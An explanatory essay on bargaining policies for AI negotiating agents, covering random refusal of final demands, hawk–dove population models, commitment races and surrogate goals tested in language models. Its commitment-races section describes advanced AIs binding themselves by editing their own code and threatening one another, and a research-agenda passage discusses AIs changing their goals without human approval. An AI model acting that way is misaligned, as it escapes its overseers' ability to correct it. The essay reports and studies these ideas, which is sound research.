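| 50% | $20 | $31.25 | $25 |
| 80% | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| 100% | $20 | $12.50 | $0 |

When an even split is fair and the seller has no alternative, the policy beats always accepting as long as the percentage of sellers who are hardliners is below the percentage they demand. That threshold is 60% if they demand 60% and 90% if they demand 90%, so a more extreme demand gives the agent more reason to risk a refusal. If true hardliners make up 10% to 13% of sellers, the share that Heggedal and colleagues estimated among their students, the principal would get about $45.

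### What could defeat the policy

The two sides may honestly disagree about what is fair. A seller who believes that fast delivery entitles it to $60 of the surplus would lose about one sale in six, even though it is not bluffing. An earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), recommends accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. If the fair outcome gives each side 12 and no agreement gives each 8, an agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side has gained nothing by claiming more. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it considers fair. Random refusal also leaves both sides with less than their fair share on average,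 since the seller who demands $60 expects just under $50 and the principal about $33.

Small disagreements rarely prevent a deal, as a demand for $52 fails only about 4% of the time. Mistakes about the seller's costs can prevent more deals. If the item really cost the seller $140, an even split would mean a price of $170. An agent that believed the cost was $100 would see this as a demand for $70 of the surplus and refuse it 29% of the time. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in to a threat. Buyers in ordinary commerce rarely know sellers' costs, so that rule would lose many good deals.

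Sellers must also know about the policy and believe it. Those who don't will keep demanding $80, which gives the principal $12.50 on average instead of $20. The principal still gains overall if the policy persuades more than one seller in five to ask for an even split. Sellers can learn about the policy by rehearsing against a publicly available agent, and 400 trials would let them estimate the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points. One suggestion in the discussion under Samin's post was to publish statistics on past decisions, so that nobody has to observe the random draws. Critics there also pointed out that a seller can commit to demanding $80 whatever the buyer's policy is, for the same reason that the buyer adopts a policy. If many sellers do this, q rises, and mutual commitment can leave both sides without a deal.

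Every refusal that the agent carries out destroys the whole $100 surplus, including the principal's $20. Against true hardliners, the policy costs the principal an average of $7.50 and the seller an average of $30 per negotiation, compared with accepting. The principal recovers this loss only through better offers from other sellers. A single purchase that nobody else will hear about brings no such offers, so the agent should use the calculation for a single encounter instead. The policy suits a company that makes thousands of small purchases better than it suits a patient buying a scarce medicine.

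The agent may also be tempted to make an exception, because when the random draw comes up "refuse", it can still get $20 by accepting. If it planned to accept 62.5% of the time, giving way on even a few of those draws makes demanding $80 profitable again. Planning to accept only 55% of the time leaves a margin, since the agent can then give way on up to one in six "refuse" draws before the demand becomes profitable.

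Having a program make the draw and block the deal is better still, because a seller cannot argue with it. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) supports this division of labour. In its small experiment, code rather than the language model detected deadlocks, and an automatic recovery step turned all five into successful meetings. The paper also warns that a judge built from the same model as the negotiator shares its blind spots, so a second copy of the agent would be a poor guard against exceptions.

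A seller who can come back after a refusal is a more serious problem. If the agent accepts the $80 demand 62.5% of the time and otherwise agrees to an even split when the seller returns, the seller expects 0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 50, or $68.75, so demanding $80 is profitable again. Samin's solution is to reject opening demands, explain the policy and bargain until the seller will go no lower, and only then make the draw. The agent must also turn down that seller's later offers. It loses some good deals this way, for example when a seller returns because its other buyer has dropped out. If the agent expects most sellers to return, it does better to refuse $80 outright and wait.

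The policy can also fail against a seller with a queue of similar buyers. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 post that one has to count the other side's opportunities elsewhere. Suppose the seller has one item and pays $3 to approach each new buyer. If every buyer accepts the $80 demand 62.5% of the time, the seller needs to approach only 0.6 more buyers on average and ends up with about $78. To make the demand unprofitable, all the buyers would have to accept it less than about 9% of the time. One agent's refusals cannot deter such a seller, but a widely used AI model might if it applied the same policy for all its users.

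### Checking whether a demand is final

Before accepting or refusing, the agent can try to find out more. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How to Deal with Threats* recommends pausing to assess a threat and warns that conceding immediately reinforces the other side's tactics. This advice is meant for human negotiators and is not an experimental result, but it fits the incentives described above.

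The agent can test a deadline by asking for more time. In the earlier example of a $140 offer that expires tonight, accepting is worth $60 and being able to wait for the rival quote is worth $68. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be real or invented, and sellers grant an extension 5% of the time if it is real and 50% of the time if it is invented. The request then succeeds 27.5% of the time. If it fails, the chance that the deadline is real rises to about 66%, and the agent should accept the offer. Asking raises the average gain from $60 to $62.20, as long as the seller does not withdraw the offer in response. The agent could also pay up to $8 for a guaranteed extension. In Pan and Zhao's experiment, most sellers who were free to reopen a lapsed offer did so, which gives some reason to expect that asking will work.

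Seeking rival offers has stronger experimental support, since the students tested by Heggedal and colleagues imitated hardliners much less often when either side could leave. But an AI agent may not look for alternatives even when they exist. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a selling agent negotiated privately with several buyers but had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Even leading models tended to fixate on the highest early bid instead of finding out whether another buyer had a larger budget. Training on profit made an agent better at probing buyers and at closing deals with the most valuable ones. A buyer's agent might have the same weakness, so its principal could require it to get a certain number of quotes before accepting any final demand.

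The agent can also refer a final demand to its principal, who has not spent an hour listening to the seller's arguments and may know about another source or be willing to do without the item. But referral takes time, which could lose the deal if the deadline is real. It also weakens the agent's commitment to its limit, since a seller who learns that the principal can approve $180 has a reason to hold out for that price in every negotiation. One way to limit this is to let the principal reject a deal or supply new facts, but not raise the agent's limit during the talks.

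A log helps the agent estimate how many sellers are bluffing. Xu and Zhu's design records offers, acceptances and cancellations to improve later estimates and let people review what the agents did. For final demands, the log should also show whether a refused seller came back. If the agent refused 20 sellers who called $180 final and 14 later offered a lower price, about 30% were probably true hardliners, and perhaps fewer, since some of the other six may have sold to someone else. An agent that always accepts never gets this evidence, and one that refuses only the sellers it distrusts learns little about the others. Random refusal avoids both problems because the refused sellers are a fair sample of everyone who made the demand.

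Records are less useful when a seller can open a new account after each failed bluff. They also help genuine hardliners, because a seller who has never changed a final price can point to the log as proof.

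## When both sides commit

A seller who succeeds by taking a hard line with flexible buyers will eventually meet a buyer who also takes a hard line. If neither can back down, both lose the whole surplus. As more bargainers take hard lines, these clashes become more common and taking a hard line earns less.

Suppose agents meet in random pairs to divide $100, each acting sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. A hardliner gets $80 from a flexible agent, who keeps $20. Two flexible agents get $50 each, and two hardliners get nothing. If h is the share of hardliners in the population, the average gains in dollars are

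hardliner: 80(1 − h)

flexible agent: 20h + 50(1 − h) = 50 − 30h

When 20% of agents are hardliners, a hardliner averages $64 and a flexible agent $44, so owners of flexible agents have a reason to switch to hardliners. When 80% are hardliners, the averages are $16 and $26, so owners of hardliners have a reason to switch to flexible agents. The population settles at 60% hardliners, where both kinds average $32. At that point, 36% of meetings end in deadlock and their surplus is lost. Everyone would get $50 if nobody took a hard line, but then any single agent could get $80 by taking one.

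Biologists call this model the hawk–dove game and use it to explain why animals of the same species do not all fight to the end. If hardliners demand D dollars, their share settles at (D − 50)/50. A demand of $60 leads to 20% hardliners and an average gain of $48, while a demand of $90 leads to 80% hardliners and an average gain of $18. The share rises with the demand because an agent that yields to a larger demand keeps less, only $10 when the demand is $90, and so risks less by clashing.

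Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds a similar limit without a population of different types. Two players each choose how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, because a player with more than half would have more to lose from a breakdown. If one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

### If AI agents always yield

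The 60% figure assumes that agents cannot recognise hardliners in advance, have no alternative deals, and copy whichever strategy has earned more. An AI agent that always yields, however much its principal loses, violates the last assumption.

If 30% of agents always yield, hardliners still settle at 60% of the whole population, because more of the other agents take a hard line. If more than 40% always yield, all the others become hardliners, and clashes are still too rare to discourage them. When 70% always yield, hardliners average $56 and those that yield average $41.

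The result changes more if buyers and sellers are separate groups, as they are in many markets. Sellers then earn more with a hard line as long as fewer than 60% of buyers are hardliners, and buyers earn more with one as long as fewer than 60% of sellers are. Suppose the market starts with 70% hardliners among sellers and 50% among buyers. A seller averages $40 with a hard line and $35 without one, while a buyer averages $24 with a hard line and $29 without one. More sellers therefore take a hard line and fewer buyers do, until every seller gets $80 and every buyer gets $20. No negotiations deadlock at that point, so sellers have no reason to soften. AI agents that give in a little too readily on one side of a market could be enough to start this shift.

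### Commitments that may not hold

The hardliners in this population never back down. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modeled bargainers who try to commit without knowing whether they will succeed. Both sides choose their demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so.

*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces Crawford's results in a simpler model. For each side, backing down costs more than the whole surplus with probability q, and otherwise costs nothing. A side with the high cost is stuck with its demand, while a side with no cost can accept the other's offer. If both can back down and do, they split the difference between their demands.

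Take q = 20% and suppose both sides of the $100 sale plan to ask for $50. The seller considers asking for $60 instead.

- With a probability of 4%, both are stuck and the seller gets nothing.
- With a probability of 16%, only the seller is stuck and it gets $60.
- With a probability of 16%, only the buyer is stuck and the seller accepts $50.
- With a probability of 64%, both are free and the seller gets $55.

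The seller averages $52.80, so it gains by asking for more. The buyer has the same incentive. If both ask for $60, neither can gain by changing its demand, and each expects $48 because 4% of the talks end in deadlock. Dutta proves that when q is below one half, every equilibrium includes some chance of deadlock.

More reliable commitments can make agreement easier. If q were 80%, a clash would leave both sides stuck 64% of the time, so neither would want to depart from an even split. But for any q there is also an equilibrium with deadlock, in which both sides demand $90 when q is 80%. An instruction that a language model usually abandons under pressure resembles a commitment with a low q. Its principal can risk an aggressive demand because the agent will probably back down if it has to, and the other principal can reason in the same way.

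Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended Crawford's analysis in 2008 and reached a bleaker conclusion. In their model a commitment either holds or fails with a fixed probability, and, as Dutta explains, both sides make the highest possible demand. If each commitment holds half the time, a quarter of the talks end in deadlock and each side averages $37.50. A side that did not try to commit would get nothing when the other's commitment held and $50 when it failed, for an average of $25. Each side therefore does better by trying to commit, although both would get $50 if neither tried. In the hawk–dove population, some agents stayed flexible because doing so still left them $20. Here the other side demands everything, so a party loses nothing by risking a clash.

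An earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), studied commitments that never fail but cost a little to make. The only equilibrium that treats the two sides alike ends in disagreement with high probability. In the equilibria where neither side chooses at random, one side takes the whole surplus.

Dutta questions the assumption that a party whose commitment fails must give way whatever the other side does. A seller that is free to choose would stand firm if it expected the buyer to concede. In another case Dutta studies, backing down can cost any amount, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly once their demands clash. Raising a demand then has a further drawback, because the other side gains less by conceding and is more likely to hold firm. If both sides face the same cost, deadlock disappears. Chlaß and Miettinen likewise note that earlier models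 predict efficient agreement when everyone knows from the start what backing down would cost. A trading platform might therefore reduce deadlocks by charging both sides the same published penalty for abandoning a demand.

The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments wear off at random and negotiators can replace them, which produces a war of attrition much like Abreu and Gul's. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as the power to commit shrinks to zero, outcomes approach a form of the Nash bargaining solution. The basic version of this solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which in the $100 sale means an even split.

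With more than two parties, the voting rule can determine whether commitments cause inefficiency. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists when agreement must be unanimous. Under any majority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the others can reach a deal without a party that has committed to demanding too much.

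In the Jena experiment, pairs in which both sides could commit almost always agreed, a better outcome than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had expected proposers not to commit, because a proposer who waits can claim whatever the responder's commitment leaves. The proposers committed anyway, mostly to half. But those commitments could not fail, so the experiment did not test the uncertainty that Crawford's result depends on. In the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders did not adjust their commitments after learning the proposer's, which suggests that some people overlook the risk of making incompatible commitments.

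### The race to commit first

In all these models, the sides commit at the same time. If one side can commit first and the other will adapt, both want to be first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could push advanced AI systems to bind themselves before they understand the consequences.

An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how its options came about, gives in to a credible threat even if the other side made it expecting that response. Such an agent also makes threats of its own whenever they seem likely to work. Reputation usually restrains both behaviors, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying. When the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, the agent that commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

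"First" here refers to what each agent has learned, not to time. If the seller predicts on Monday that the buyer will commit on Tuesday to paying no more than $120, and adapts, the buyer has effectively moved first. An agent therefore gains by committing before it learns much about the others, although learning more would help it choose a better commitment.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

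These two standards can differ even in a simple sale. Suppose a law caps the price in the running example at $150. The seller can then gain at most $50 and the buyer at most $100. The Nash solution is a price of $150, which gives each side $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about $133, which gives each side two-thirds of its maximum. If the seller has committed to refusing any price below $150 and the buyer to refusing any price above about $133, they cannot trade, even though each only meant to protect itself from exploitation. In Kokotajlo's example, the two AIs are far more powerful and have committed to heavy punishment, so they end up at war.

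Kokotajlo suggests that AIs might be more prone to this than people. They could bind themselves by changing their own code, and might find it easier to prove that they had done so. Their victims might be unable to retaliate, and they might care less about reputation. One objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for many similar arguments, and so could not do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but would not count on it, and describes the post's claims as "weakly held". For AI agents that shop or sell today, the difficulty of proving to a counterparty that a principal cannot change the agent's mandate limits the race.

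### Attempts to stop the race

An agent could refuse to reward commitments that others make to exploit it. An updateless agent does this by following the policy that would have looked best before it learned what the other side had done. If a seller has committed to $180, an updateless buyer might turn down the $20 it could still gain, because a general policy of refusing gives sellers no reason to make such commitments. Refusing with a set probability is a milder version of the same idea. Kokotajlo replies that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once. An agent with limited computing power must still decide how long to think before becoming updateless, so it again faces pressure to stop thinking too soon.

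The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses conditional commitments in a 2026 research agenda. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may do so before either learns that their demands are incompatible. Each could add a clause that cancels its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI that sees this clause in the other's commitment can demand 60% knowing the other will back down, so each may prefer to commit without the clause.

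A compulsory delay might work better. A trading platform could treat every commitment as provisional for an hour and let the party that committed second withdraw after seeing the first commitment. Two agents that had unknowingly made clashing demands would then have time to avoid a deadlock. However, the second agent might still stand firm to build a reputation, or bind itself by some means outside the platform. Committing first would still be an advantage, so agents would keep racing to do it even if they deadlocked less often.

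*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not need such help because there is no real hurry. An agent can refuse to look at the other side's commitment until it has chosen its own, and it can take as long as it likes to choose. If both sides do this, neither can force the other to adapt, and each has a reason to claim about half.

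The post also proposes a way to keep small misjudgements from becoming disasters. If each side claims 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the pie instead of all of it. If both claimed 60% under the same rule, each would end up with only 20%.

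The post's author at first gave this solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw: an agent might do better by making an exception for any opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. Giving in to such opponents would not encourage anyone to commit, since they would have committed anyway, but it would let agents that commit blindly win again.

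A commenter answered that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to become rigid. If unfair bargainers routinely hid behind rigid successors, others would learn to suspect and refuse every rigid party. The threat of refusal deters only bargainers that can at least roughly foresee it before they commit. The author thought even fairly simple minds might be able to do this, but was unsure.

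### Making a failed threat less harmful

Another approach accepts that some bargaining will fail and tries to reduce the damage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob's AI agent will decide how to respond.

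Bob first gives the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. He tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

To put numbers on this, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and gain Alice $300, while the advertisements would cost Bob $500.

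| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses, Alice runs the advertisements | Agent refuses, Alice burns the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's result | +$300 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Bob's actual result | −$300 | −$500 | $0 |
| Result as the agent weighs it | −$300 | −$500 | −$500 |

If the agent gives in 80% of the time to either threat, Alice expects to gain $220 from either one. Bob expects to lose $340 if she threatens him with advertisements and $240 if she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal therefore saves Bob $100 on average at no cost to Alice, but she is still as likely to take the market from him as before.

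Alice has no reason yet to prefer the new threat. Bob could have the agent care slightly more about burned money than about advertisements, so that threatening to burn money works slightly better for her. He could also make the agent less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if Alice failed to understand the surrogate goal and still threatened him with advertisements. Alice must also believe that the agent cares about burned money, or she will go back to threatening advertisements.

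A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. They do not have to agree on what is fair or who would have won. In another kind, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated conflict instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

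### When a softer landing encourages harder demands

An improvement that harms no one while strategies stay fixed can do harm if it changes which strategies people choose. In the hawk–dove population, suppose two hardliners whose demands clash now each receive $20, the same as either would have got by giving in. With 60% hardliners, this raises a hardliner's average from $32 to $44, while a flexible agent still averages $32. More agents therefore take a hard line, until all of them do and everyone gets $20, less than the $32 they averaged when clashes ended in deadlock.

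The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A party should therefore agree to such an arrangement only if the other side will not use it to demand more. One possible test is that the other side demands the same share whether or not its counterpart takes part. A bargainer that always demands 60% would pass, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. It would fail a stricter test that compared its demand with that 50%. The group has not settled whether the stricter test is necessary.

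Timing may be crucial for surrogate goals. An agent that already has a surrogate goal treats threats against that goal as real losses, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. If a principal sets the demands before adding the surrogate goal, it sets them expecting to lose nothing when threats are carried out. The Center also warns that developers could block this option by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval even when no human can be reached. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but is not certain enough to rely on it.

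### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat the same way as an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the agent should ignore, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

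The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step method used separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
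- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its prompt shows that a threat is harmless. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives only the ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to each of the two kinds of threat. Fine-tuning brought the two rates closest together, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order held across the models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its three-step results were usable for only 55 scenarios.

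A surrogate goal would be a nuisance if the agent pursued it when nobody was making threats, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 other scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they did not. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step method had little or no such effect, and the researchers favour it overall.

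In their preliminary trials, the researchers also found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so a counterparty would hardly need a credible threat. The models did this until the researchers instructed them not to.

The agents in these tests could only give in or refuse, and no opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that a model can respond as required, but not that a real threatener would trust it to do so and switch to the harmless threat.

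### How often a safe improvement exists

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies how many conflicts allow such an improvement. It uses token games, in which players choose moves on paper and a binding agreement turns the result into real actions and payments. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original but pays everyone at least as much in every case, the players should be willing to switch to it without agreeing on who would have won the original.

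One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which each player loses 9 in a crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player also has a move that nobody would choose alone, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Under the agreement, when the tokens show the first player keeping going and the second swerving, the second makes that move and the first pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. Similar arrangements move the remaining payoffs halfway towards 5, so each player loses only 2 in a token crash. Every payoff's distance from 5 is halved, so the players' incentives stay the same.

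Payments between the players cannot help the hawk–dove population in this way. In three of the four possible meetings, the players already receive the full $100 between them, so neither can get more unless the other gets less. Only the deadlock can be improved, and making it less painful without changing anything else turned everyone into a hardliner.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this kind of problem by bringing in an outside bettor. In the $100 sale, the two sides would agree that the sale will always go ahead, but that if both take a hard line, the entire $100 goes to whoever holds a security that they sell before bargaining. A buyer who expects a clash 36% of the time would pay up to $36 for it. At that price, each side gets $18 whatever happens next. Two hardliners still get nothing from the sale itself, so a hard line is no more attractive than before. Each side's average gain rises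 from $32 to $50, so no surplus is lost.

The scheme has strict conditions. Neither side must commit to a demand before the security is sold, since the two sides could raise its price by making a clash more likely. The bettor must have no influence over the bargaining, and the price should stay hidden until the bargaining is over so that neither side learns from it how the other is likely to behave. The agreement must be impossible to cancel after a clash, when both sides would rather keep the $100 and share it.

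To see how widely the other methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements far more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because each player could favour one that gave it more of the gains. Two hardliners could therefore agree that they should avoid deadlock but still fail to agree on how.
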